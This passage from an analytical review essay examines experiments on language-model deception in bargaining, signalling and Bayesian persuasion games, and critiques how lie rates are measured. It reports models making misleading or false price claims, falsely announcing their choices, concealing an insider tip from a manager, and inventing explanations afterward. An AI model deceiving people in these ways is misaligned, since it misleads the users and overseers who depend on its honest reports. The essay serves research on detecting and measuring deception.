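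The prompt gives each model its role, its own price, a short description of the character it plays and the bargaining rules. It also gives either the other side's exact price or a range for it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mention no instruction to lie or to be honest in describing the prompt, and they stress that they gave no special reward for deception.

GPT-5.2 read each conversation, with both true prices in view, and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. A bargainer that only keeps its price secret should therefore score 2. The table covers the games in which one side knew both prices and the other knew only a range.

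| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

All five models scored well below 2. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, outright lies were rare but misleading statements were common. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. This is misleading rather than plainly false, because "fair" is vague. In another game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a specific minimum price about a dollar above its real one, which is a lie by any of the definitions.

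The same judge rated how readily the uninformed side believed what it heard, again from 0 to 4, where 2 meant it assessed claims critically. Averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, so these models were slightly too trusting.

Yet the informed side usually got the worse deal. In theory, knowing the other side's limit should help, but informed sellers and buyers received only 28 to 42 per cent of the gains from trade. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side moved towards it. The informed side might have done even worse without its misleading statements, but testing this would require a version in which it could only bargain honestly.

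### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's share of the gains from trade, or zero if there was no deal. Unlike the prosecutors, which were rewarded according to a judge's belief, these models benefited from a false statement only if it led to a better price.

Training made the models tougher bargainers. Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the gap between the two sides' limits. Training only the seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent of the gap, depending on the training method. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

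The honesty ratings also fell, by 0.35 for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it reached fewer deals than before. In some versions, the two sides together lost 14 per cent of the available gains as a result. The seller's honesty rating fell in self-play too, by 0.24 to 0.43 in games where neither side knew the other's price.

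Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training for profit produces deceptive policies, but their own account of the messages makes this less certain. In their printed self-play example, the trained and untrained models exchange nearly identical pleasantries, and only the offers become more extreme. They attribute the problem to the offers rather than the language. A very high asking price is aggressive, but it is not a false statement about the seller's limit.

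The honesty rating is supposed to cover claims about the model's own price, but the judge sees the whole conversation, including the offers. It may have given lower ratings partly because the offers were so far from the true limits. Rating the messages without the offers would show how much of the drop in ratings came from what the models said. For now, the evidence that training made the models harder bargainers is much stronger than the evidence that it made them lie more.

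### False announcements of a choice

A model can also misrepresent what it has done or is about to do. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested this with 18 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 to the reasoning models Magistral Small and GPT OSS 120B. The model chooses A or B and then writes a message to the other player, who has not yet chosen. The basic prompts don't mention deception. A human and a language model labelled which choice each message announced, and a second human settled disagreements.

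In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the model wins by matching and has chosen A. If it writes "I've decided to choose B", an opponent who believes this will pick A to differ, and the model will win. If it had truthfully said A, the same opponent would have picked B and the model would have lost.

Taylor and Bergen call a false announcement deceptive only if the model would benefit from having it believed. They make no claim about intentions, and compare the models to birds that act injured, which can mislead a predator without thinking about what the predator believes.

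A comparison of Matching Pennies with a game in which every outcome is worth zero tested whether the models responded to incentives. Eleven of the 18 models made more false announcements in Matching Pennies. When the other player chose before the model wrote its message, a false announcement could not help, and 11 models made fewer of them.

These comparisons are more informative than the rates alone because models also make mistakes. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in its family, often produced mismatches that served no purpose. A fixed tendency to confuse A with B would produce about as many false announcements in every version, so it cannot explain why false announcements became less common when lying was useless.

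The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about one half. Taylor and Bergen point out that theory predicts this rate when both players are fully rational. A model that always misstated its choice would reveal it as clearly as an honest model would, since an opponent who knew the habit could reverse the message. The message hides the choice only if the two are unrelated, in which case the message is false half of the time. Taylor and Bergen caution that the observed rate is weak evidence of such reasoning, and a model that chose its messages at random would reach the same rate.

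The comparison with a cooperative game was less clear. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if both choose A, but B is safe. Taylor and Bergen list four models with significantly more false announcements in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt, although their discussion mentions only one. Across all the models, the model announced A but chose B in 244 Stag Hunt games, and announced B but chose A in 66.

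Taylor and Bergen suggest that the 244 could still be self-interested, because the model protects itself by choosing the safe option, B. But in the payoffs they print, a player who chooses B gets 10 whatever the other does, so lying about the choice doesn't help the model. It does harm a partner who believes the message and chooses A, because that partner gets nothing. This doesn't fit their account of deception as a rational response to incentives. A more ordinary explanation is that the model recommends cooperation in its message because that is the best outcome for both, even though it has already chosen not to risk it.

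Models that did better on two separate reasoning tests also tended to respond more to the incentives. The rank correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6 in most comparisons (1 would mean identical rankings). The reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Mistral's small model made many more false announcements in Matching Pennies than the versions without reasoning training. But the versions may also differ in other parts of their training, and Taylor and Bergen treat the link between reasoning and response to incentives only as a correlation.

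### Asking for honesty

Taylor and Bergen also added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt for Matching Pennies. False announcements became significantly less common in eight of the 18 models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped making them, but Llama 3 70B still made them often.

The honesty prompt in the adviser game had almost no effect by comparison. At a bias of 0.01, nearly every number the models reported included the bias, and a third of the prompts had told them that accurate and honest communication was important. Most models must therefore have added the bias despite this instruction.

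The difference may come from what the messages mean. "I've decided to choose B" is false if the model has chosen A, so a reminder about lying clearly applies. A bare "0.52" can be false only if it is a report of the state. The honesty prompt also gives the sender's payoff but, unlike the other two prompts, leaves out what the receiver wants. A model given this prompt could reasonably conclude that it should recommend the action with the highest stated payoff, which is the state plus the bias.

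## Do receivers reason as the theory assumes?

A sender's best message depends on how the receiver will respond, whether or not anything binds the sender to a scheme. The textbook solution assumes that the receiver applies Bayes' rule and acts as soon as the belief reaches the threshold. If the employer wants to be 60 per cent sure before hiring, the professor's best lie rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and a professor who kept to 1/2 would get nobody hired.

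A professor who writes to many employers may not know how sure each one needs to be before hiring. Suppose a share $s$ of them hire a student who is at least 50 per cent likely to be good, and the rest require 60 per cent. A lie rate of 1/2 persuades only the first group and gets $2s/3$ of his students hired on average, while a lie rate of 1/3 persuades all employers and gets 5/9 hired. The lower rate is better for him if more than one in six employers require 60 per cent.

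### Persuasion with people

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) had people play a game with the same prior and threshold belief as the letter game. Their December 2021 manuscript gives the details. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and one is drawn at random. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a strong student, and guessing red corresponds to hiring the student. For each colour, the sender chooses how often to send "red", "blue" or a blank message, and the receiver sees these choices.

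The researchers varied commitment by letting senders secretly choose again after seeing the ball. The message came from the announced scheme with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and otherwise from the secret choice. They also varied whether senders could lie. In half of the versions, senders could send any message. In the other half, they could withhold the colour by sending a blank message but could not misstate it. The subjects were 384 New York University undergraduates, who each played one version in a fixed role for 25 paid rounds, with randomly changing partners. The analysis covers the last ten rounds.

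In theory, commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. When senders can lie, their messages convey nothing without commitment, so commitment makes them more informative. When senders can only withhold information, like the prosecutor who cannot fake evidence, commitment makes their messages less informative. Without it they reveal every red ball, but with it they can stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones.

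To measure how much information senders gave, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an imaginary receiver who applies Bayes' rule. Full honesty scores 1, useless messages score 0, and the optimal strategy scores 0.5.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
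| Senders can only withhold, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can only withhold, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved the scores in the predicted directions. But with full commitment, senders who could lie and senders who could not should have produced the same score, and those who could not lie gave far more information.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to "commitment blindness", playing under commitment as if there were none. In the version with lying and 80 per cent commitment, 46 per cent of the strategies were close to the theory's prediction, but in another 30 per cent the sender said "red" for almost every ball, both in the announced scheme and in the secret revision. A receiver who sees such a scheme has no reason to guess red. When senders could not lie, the same blindness led them to reveal everything. An aversion to lying would not explain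 the gap, because it would have raised the scores of senders who were free to lie. The experiment does not show whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

### How the receivers responded

The clearest evidence on receivers comes from an additional treatment in the supplement to the 2022 article. It had 70 participants and used full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue", so it tests the two-state game directly. The senders' score was 0.41, closer to the predicted 0.5 than with three messages.

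Receivers should have guessed red whenever the posterior was at least 1/2. They guessed red 57 per cent of the time when it was above 1/2 and 11 per cent of the time when it was below. Some guessed blue even when the message made red practically certain.

The label on the message also affected receivers' guesses, though in theory it should make no difference. With a posterior of at least 1/2, receivers guessed red 62 per cent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 per cent if it was "blue". These raw figures may exaggerate the label's effect, because messages with posteriors of at least 1/2 can still differ in how strongly they indicate red. When Fréchette and colleagues controlled for the exact posterior in their data, the word "red" still had a small but significant effect.

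Most receivers were consistent. Fréchette and colleagues estimated the threshold of evidence that best explained each receiver's guesses. They found that 46 per cent of receivers never departed from a single threshold, and 89 per cent followed one in more than four fifths of their guesses. But the thresholds differed widely. Only a third were within ten percentage points of the threshold that a Bayesian receiver's guesses would have produced. The other receivers were either sceptical and wanted too much evidence, or gullible and accepted too little.

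If individual receivers switch abruptly but at different beliefs, their average response changes gradually with belief. A sender who doesn't know where a particular receiver switches cares about this average. In the extreme case where the chance of a hire equalled the employer's belief, the averaging rule would fix the professor's payoff at 1/3 however he designed the letters.

The response in the laboratory was less extreme. For the three-message version, Fréchette and colleagues estimated what each strategy would earn against typical receivers. Full honesty earned more than uninformative messages, and a mixture of truth and lies earned more than full honesty, as the theory predicts. The best mixture scored 0.60 on their measure, which corresponds to a lie rate of about 0.37 and leaves the receiver 57 per cent sure that a favourable claim is true. The textbook rate of 1/2 is therefore too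 high against these receivers, much as it is against an employer who learns from a record of 100 cases.

Senders did not fully adjust when receivers became harder to persuade. In another treatment, with 72 people, a correct guess of blue still paid the receiver $2, but a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents. This raised the threshold for guessing red to 3/4 and lowered the best lie rate from 1/2 to 1/6. Fréchette and colleagues measured the difference between the average posterior for red balls and for blue ones, which grows as senders become more honest. In theory it should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose only from 0.30 to 0.42. A sizeable group of senders still used a scheme that would have persuaded a Bayesian receiver at the old threshold but could not at the new one.

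People may behave more as the theory predicts when the task is simpler. Fréchette and colleagues mention an experiment by Quyen Nguyen in which senders picked from a short list of strategies, and a large fraction chose well given how receivers behaved.

### Grether's model of belief errors

A high threshold does not reveal why a receiver wants so much evidence. One employer may consider a bad hire especially costly, while another misjudges how much a letter proves. The economist David Grether's model describes the second kind of employer with two parameters. In terms of odds, with truth rate $x$ and lie rate $y$, the belief after a favourable claim satisfies

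$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the weight on the prior, and $\beta$ is the weight on the message. When both are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A receiver with $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to how common strong students are. A receiver infers too little from the letter if $\beta$ is below 1 and too much if $\beta$ is above 1.

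In the letter game the prior odds are 1/2 and the professor recommends every strong student, so an employer who hires at even odds will accept any lie rate up to

$$y^*=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

An employer who learns too little from the signal ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$) accepts a lie rate of at most 1/4, while one who gives the prior half its proper weight ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$) accepts a rate of up to 0.71. If both parameters are 0.5, the employer's beliefs are wrong, but the limit is still 1/2 because the two errors cancel at even odds.

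The employer who accepts a lie rate of at most 1/4 behaves like one who applies Bayes' rule but demands a belief of 2/3. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the prior. If only one student in five were strong, the first employer would accept a lie rate of at most 1/16 and the second at most 1/8.

### Language models as simulated receivers

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tests whether language models can imitate receivers who make such errors. The models played the court in Old Bailey trials and saw the evidence over three rounds, with the most incriminating items either first or last. The researchers described an updating rule in the prompt, such as Bayes' rule, Grether's model or a rule that keeps beliefs near a starting point.

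Models reportedly convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. A difference in the first round is not an error, because the two orders have revealed different evidence by then. The order should stop mattering only in the last round, when the models have seen all the evidence either way.

The larger models did respond to the prompts. When the incriminating evidence came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 55.5 per cent of cases after the first round if told to follow Bayes' rule, and in 88 per cent if told to read too much into the evidence. However, the same change of instruction also raised its rate from 11.6 to 41.2 per cent when the evidence most favourable to the defendant came first. Grether's formula predicts a rise there only if that evidence still points weakly towards guilt. If it points towards innocence, a court that over-reacts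 should convict less. Some of the increase might therefore come from the model treating the instruction as one to convict more.

Small models followed the rules poorly, so the researchers trained three of them by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the belief the formula gives. During training, the models had to imitate several kinds of court. The table shows the average error on 150 test cases.

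| Model | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.266 | 0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.280 | 0.232 |

The average reduction was 26.5 per cent. The researchers describe the test parameters as lying outside the training range, but according to the ranges they print, this is only partly true. In training, Grether's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could take any value from 0 to 2, which includes all of their test values. About half of the test values for the other two rules also fall within their training ranges.

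In a harder test, models trained only on Grether's rule had to follow other rules. Errors again fell, from 0.281 to 0.226 for Llama, from 0.260 to 0.245 for Qwen and from 0.255 to 0.183 for Mistral. The improvement carried over best to Bayes' rule, which is Grether's model with both parameters equal to 1.

Even the smallest of these errors is large for a persuasion game. After a recommendation, the correct belief is 0.56 at a lie rate of 0.4, where the employer should hire, and 0.45 at a lie rate of 0.6, where the employer should refuse. A simulated employer whose belief is typically off by 0.17 could easily get either decision wrong.

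The simulated courts were still useful for training senders. Senders trained against a mixture of courts changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than senders trained only against Bayesian ones, including when they faced GPT-5-mini.

These tests show how closely a model follows a formula, but not whether the formula describes people. To test the formula on people, the researchers fitted Grether's two parameters to the verdicts of 446 Old Bailey sessions, covering 56,623 cases. The stronger models matched the real verdicts about 4.7 to 9.1 per cent better when prompted with the fitted parameters than when prompted with a description of a judge's character. This is some evidence that the parameters capture something about the courts. But a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the strength of the evidence in the dataset. If the fit relied on those ratings, a court that seems to over-react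 may have found the testimony stronger than Gemini rated it.

### A receiver who bargains

An employer might also refuse a recommendation at even odds because he wants better terms. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the receiver learns the scheme before any message arrives. If the employer also knows the professor's payoffs, he can work out what each side will get from the scheme. He can also ignore the letters, which leaves both sides with what they would have had without them.

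In the letter game, the professor's payoff of $(1+2\varepsilon)/3$ and the employer's of $(1-2\varepsilon)/3$ add up to 2/3, so the professor divides a fixed sum by choosing a lie rate $\varepsilon$ of up to 1/2. The employer can only accept this division or refuse it and leave both with nothing, much like the second player in the ultimatum game.

According to Lin and colleagues, the standard theory gives the sender two advantages, because the professor both knows the student and proposes the terms. If the employer could commit first to hiring only under full honesty, the professor's best reply would be to write honest letters, and each side would get 1/3. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, also leads to honest letters. The product is $(1-4\varepsilon^2)/9$, which is largest when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

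The employer cannot easily make a credible threat to refuse. Once the professor has committed to a lie rate of 0.4, the employer gains 1/15 per student by hiring and nothing by refusing, so in a single round he should hire. If they will meet again, he may give up that small gain to lower the professor's payoff by 0.6 and get better terms later, much as the receivers in Li and colleagues' five-round games retaliated against too much deception.

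Lin and colleagues tested this account with language models in 87 settings. These included one-off and repeated bargaining and persuasion, with stories such as splitting coins or grading students. The prompts told the models to be rational and self-interested. The researchers first screened five models on 62 settings with known solutions, and only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed. The correlation between a model's answers and the solutions was 0.89 for o3, 0.85 for R1, and 0.28 to 0.49 for the other three.

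Repeated persuasion has no agreed solution, so the researchers predicted that it would resemble repeated bargaining. A player who always proposes should take nearly everything, while players who take turns should divide the gains fairly. The two models' results correlated with these predictions at 0.94 and 0.93. When the same player always proposed, that player earned 0.66 out of a possible 0.67 in o3's persuasion games. When the players took turns, the final proposer earned an average of 0.49 in persuasion and 0.40 in bargaining.

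Lin and colleagues report that ten of the 12 runs with alternating roles ended near 0.33, the equal division, and two near 0.66. This split matches the average for the bargaining games but not the one for the persuasion games, which was 0.49 with a spread of 0.17. We would expect those figures if about half of the runs ended near each value, so taking turns may have led to an equal division in only about half of the persuasion games.

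The screening is a larger problem, because Lin and colleagues kept only the models that agreed with established theory, told them to be rational, and then found that they agreed with an extension of that theory. If Fréchette and colleagues had kept only the receivers whose thresholds were within ten points of the Bayesian ones, they would have dropped two thirds of their receivers and concluded that people reason much as the theory assumes. Lin and colleagues do not report how the three rejected models behaved in repeated persuasion, so readers cannot tell whether the screening changed the result.

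They can reply that they used the models to calculate equilibria, and that it makes sense to check a calculator on problems with known answers. This is a fair defence of the screening, but it limits the conclusion to what rational players would do, and a proof would be better evidence for that. The experiment provides little evidence about whether an ordinary receiver, human or machine, would bargain over a scheme.

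### Wording that carries no information

The receivers' errors so far have concerned the evidence in a message. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a message called a framing, which is the same in every state. Its example is a clothing brand that uses one slogan for a whole line of products. The slogan cannot distinguish good products from bad ones, but it may change what a customer expects before seeing any of them. The brand can then offer discounts that depend on the product, and the customer updates on those by Bayes' rule.

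In their model, the framing changes the receiver's prior. Suppose the professor begins every letter with "Our department attracts remarkable students". Because the sentence is in every letter, it gives the employer no reason to prefer one student to another. If it still raises the employer's prior from 1/3 to 2/5, the highest lie rate he will accept rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The professor can now get 7/9 of the students hired. The employer thinks each recommended student is strong with probability 1/2, but the true figure is 3/7, so he loses an average of 1/9 per student. With the textbook strategy, he did no worse than without letters, but framing can remove that guarantee because it depends on a correct prior.

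Framing is also risky for a sender who cannot adjust the scheme. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the scheme is fixed, a tiny change in the receiver's prior can abruptly change the sender's payoff. In the letter game, an employer with a prior of 1/3 is only just willing to hire when the lie rate is 1/2. If an awkward opening sentence lowered his prior to 0.33, he would hire nobody, and the professor's payoff would fall from 2/3 to zero. A professor who could choose the lie rate again would lower it to 0.49 and still earn about 0.66. This fits another of their results, that the payoff changes smoothly when the sender optimises the scheme for each framing.

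Dütting and colleagues use language models to search for slogans and to estimate the beliefs those slogans produce. They call their tests of these estimates preliminary. Their framework also allows for cases where framing reasonably changes a receiver's beliefs. For example, if only good departments boasted about their students, an employer would be right to raise his prior after reading such a boast.

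In the verbalised letter game, a style such as "positive" can change how many weak students the professor recommends, and it can also make every letter more persuasive at the same lie rate. The game does not separate these effects. An experimenter could measure the second by telling the employer the true rates, keeping the recommendations fixed, and adding the same sentence to every letter. Any change in hiring would then come from the wording, since the letters would carry the same information about each student as before.

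## What can a lie rate in these games show about a model's honesty?

Suppose a language model plays the professor and recommends 45 of 100 weak students. Concluding that the model is dishonest requires assuming that the letters were misleading, that the model wrote them because they would mislead, and that it would behave similarly outside the game. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the 45 per cent figure is accurate.

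Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish behavioural deception, where misleading text is a side effect of training, from strategic deception, where a system selects misleading text to advance an objective. To establish strategic deception, they ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. A lie rate alone provides none of this evidence, which has to come from how the rate changes when the experimenter changes the game.

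### Permission to lie

Li and colleagues told the model playing the professor to act out of self-interest and explicitly allowed it to mislead. A model that then recommends weak students may just be following the role it was given. The model itself gains nothing when the employer hires, because Li and colleagues did not retrain it. The professor's reward exists only as a description in the prompt and as a score that guides the search for writing styles.

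Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured how much instructions of this kind matter in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, asks whether it knew beforehand, and it must answer yes or no. Shkolnikov read the probability of each answer directly from the model and calculated the share that went to the concealing one:

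$$q_D=\frac{P(D)}{P(D)+P(T)},$$

where $D$ is the concealing answer and $T$ the truthful one.

One prompt gave Alpha the goal of protecting its gains and explained that naming the source would forfeit them. Another added a tactic, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. This raised the concealing share by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned before answering, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it gave away the answer, the differences were about 36 and 29 points. He did not preregister this experiment, but the differences are large.

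The one-sentence permission in the letter game falls somewhere between these two prompts, because it presents concealment and falsehood as options without instructing the professor to use them. Part of the lie rate may therefore come from this permission rather than from the payoffs.

The role itself may also increase concealment. When concealment protected the gains, telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns raised the concealing share by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen. When concealment forfeited the gains, the same instruction still raised it by 3 and 4 points, although a trader who wanted high returns should have become more open. The wording may have evoked a ruthless trader regardless of the payoffs. However, the models also did poorly on questions about the payoffs, so they may not have noticed that concealment now forfeited the gains.

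A lie rate is still useful for some purposes when the model was allowed to lie. A company could give a deployed model much the same instructions as Li and colleagues gave the professor, and its customers would then read the letters. In that case the rate measures how far the model will go along with a dishonest operator.

### What a search for prompts finds

The lie rates in the main study also come from a search that keeps the writing styles with the highest payoffs. In the earlier example, the professor recommended 80 per cent of weak students in a "positive" style and none in a "candid" one. The best mixture used the positive style five times in eight, which gave a lie rate of 1/2. A more scrupulous model might recommend only 60 per cent of weak students when told to be positive. The search would then use that style five times in six, and the lie rate would still be 1/2, since $\tfrac56\times0.6=\tfrac12$.

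A successful search can therefore hide differences between models. It shows what somebody can lead a model to do. The search would reveal a limit only if no style raised the model's lie rate to 1/2. The rate under a neutral prompt, before any search, would be better evidence of what the model tends to do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they control the models only through writing style, and that simulations with language models may not carry over to real interactions.

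### What a low rate can mean

A model that recommends only five weak students in 100 might be honest. It might also have missed that the professor gains from every hire. Or it might have tried to praise weak students, but in letters so lukewarm that the scoring model classified them as refusals.

The experimenter can check whether the model understood the incentive by asking, "Would you gain if the employer hired this student?" The question should go to a separate copy of the conversation so it cannot influence the letter. Shkolnikov did this with his questions about payoffs. When the models failed these questions, he reported the results but did not treat them as evidence about how the models respond to payoffs.

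Asking the model afterwards why it wrote a letter is much less informative. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the prompt told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Every run was identical up to that question, so the models could not have made different choices earlier. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models named it with about 99.9 per cent probability. The reasons they gave for a choice also changed to fit whichever option they had named. A model that explains a false recommendation may likewise be making up the explanation when asked.

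The reasoning a model writes before its message is better evidence, but it is still hard to interpret. Taylor and Bergen found that the four reasoning models they tested wrote more reasoning before announcing their choice falsely than before announcing it truthfully. The evidence was mixed on whether the models also used more words such as "mislead" and "trick".

The model may also be recalling the answer from its training data. The courtroom example opens the best-known article on Bayesian persuasion, so the training data probably includes both the example and its solution. Li and colleagues made recognition easier by putting a published description of each game in the prompt. Taylor and Bergen acknowledge a similar problem with their own games, though they argue that the added message makes simple recall less likely. They also point out that searching the training data for matching text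 would probably miss this kind of recall, and that outsiders cannot search the data of closed models.

Changing the numbers is a more practical test. If two students in five are strong, instead of one in three, the professor's best lie rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A model that was only repeating the memorized textbook answer of 1/2 would then seem to be choosing to lie less. The experimenter could also keep the numbers and change the story to an unfamiliar one. If the lie rate changed, the model would be responding to the story as well as to the incentives.

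### Rates that come from chance

Shkolnikov describes a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and not admit it, though nothing in the machine responds to what anyone will believe.

A language model's answers also depend partly on chance, because the software usually draws each word at random from the probabilities the model assigns. Shkolnikov asked Gemma and Qwen simple counting questions about an equipment log, with nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The sampling settings made a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, and some false answers came up even though the model had ranked the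 true one higher.

Shkolnikov concludes that the ranking of the possible answers by probability is better evidence of a deceitful preference than the sampled answer. This works for a factual question but not for a persuasion game, where the best strategy is random. Under the textbook strategy, a prosecutor accuses every guilty defendant and accuses each innocent one with probability 3/7. He gives the truthful answer a probability of 4/7 when the defendant is innocent, so he ranks the truth first in every case and never has a deceitful preference by Shkolnikov's criterion.

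The lie rate can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If the verdict depends on a single word, this prosecutor's lie rate is 0.43 at a temperature of 1 and 0.36 at 0.5. At zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, he never accuses an innocent defendant. The model is the same in all three cases, so a lie rate is hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports the temperature.

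How the lie rate changes with incentives is more informative than the rate itself. The table shows the lie rates that different explanations predict in five versions of the letter game. In the fourth, the employer loses 3 from a weak hire instead of 1. In the fifth, the professor gains 1 from a strong hire but loses 1 from a weak one, so he and the employer want the same outcome.

| Explanation | One in three strong | One in five strong | Two in five strong | Weak hire costs 3 | Shared interests |
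|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy against an informed employer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Exploiting a trusting employer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed habit or remembered answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Honesty, or failure to see the incentive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the textbook version, a strategist and a model that tosses a coin for every weak student have the same lie rate, 1/2. In the version where one student in five is strong, the strategist's rate falls to 1/4 while the other model's stays at 1/2. An experimenter needs about 58 weak students in each version to distinguish these two rates (at the 5 per cent significance level, with 80 per cent power). Results that match the last row still need a comprehension check, because an honest model and a confused one can produce the same rates.

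### What the score leaves out

In the two-message version of the game, another model reduces each letter to "recommend" or "do not recommend". Three letters that recommend the same weak student therefore count as one lie each, even if they mislead in different ways. One might invent an internship, another might leave out her failed courses, and a third might truthfully say that she never missed a seminar, which suggests she is more diligent than her work shows. A letter that invents a prize but advises against hiring her does not count as a lie.

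Shi and colleagues name the three methods used in these letters. *Fabrication* is stating something false, *omission* is failing to provide relevant true information, and *pragmatic distortion* is misleading with statements that are technically true. They surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models and found that all of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

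In the persuasion games, a prosecutor can withhold proof of innocence, or mention it and play it down, and the police can truthfully announce a zone that is only half patrolled. But the lie rate records only which conclusion a message favours. This limitation matters more for recent models if their messages are mostly misleading without being false, as in the price negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran.

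The taxonomy also sorts deception by subject, and the three games cover much less of that range. The professor and the prosecutor make claims about the world, and the police make claims about their own plans. No sender has to report how confident it is, where its information came from, what it can do, how it reached a conclusion or what its real goals are. The receivers also resemble users more than they resemble the people who test or train a model. Shi and colleagues warn that a model that is honest with users might still deceive evaluators, and only 16 per cent of the benchmarks cover deception of evaluators.

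The games could still help test omission and pragmatic distortion, which most benchmarks neglect. According to Shi and colleagues, omission is hard to test because somebody has to specify what the model should have said. In the letter game, the student file already lists the relevant facts, so the experimenter can count how many unfavourable ones the letter leaves out. Pragmatic distortion is hard to test because it depends on what the reader infers. In a persuasion game, the experimenter can ask the receiver for a probability and compare it with the truth.

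One suitable measure of the receiver's error is the squared difference between that probability and the true state, counted as 1 for a strong student and 0 for a weak one. With no letters, the employer puts every student at 1/3, and the average error is

$$\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac13\right)^2+\tfrac23\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac29\approx0.22 .$$

Under the professor's best strategy, the employer assigns a probability of 1/2 to two thirds of the students and is right about the rest, so his average error falls to $\tfrac23\times\tfrac14\approx0.17$. The letters mislead him about some students but leave him better informed on average than he would be without them. If he fully believed every recommendation, he would be entirely wrong about a third of the students, and his average error would be 0.33.

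The lie rate is 1/2 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the employer reads the letters. Researchers should therefore calculate the error both for the actual employer and for an ideal one who knows how often the professor makes false recommendations.

### What the receiver already knows

A sender that lies to change someone's belief has no reason to lie to someone who already knows the truth. Shkolnikov tested this by telling the models either that Amy knew nothing about the trade beyond their report, or that she had already seen the tip. In both cases, the report had no effect on Alpha's gains. When Amy had not seen the tip, the concealing share was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen.

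The differences behind these averages varied greatly with the wording of the question. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on questions like "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", where answering "no" conceals the tip, but only 8 and 1 on questions where answering "yes" conceals it. If Shkolnikov had asked only the second kind of question, he would have found almost no effect in Qwen.

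Another weakness of the comparison is that the sentence stating that Amy already knows also repeats that Alpha received the information before it was public. The models may have answered more truthfully because the prompt repeated the true answer, not because concealment had become pointless. A version in which someone other than Amy has seen the tip would test this, since the prompt would repeat the fact but Amy still would not know it.

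In a follow-up, Shkolnikov varied how much Amy had on record and whether she would read the report or only file it. The first run failed its comprehension checks. In the revised run, the models did not clearly register the intermediate level of knowledge. He concludes that the experiment does not show that the models were responding to a possible change in Amy's belief.

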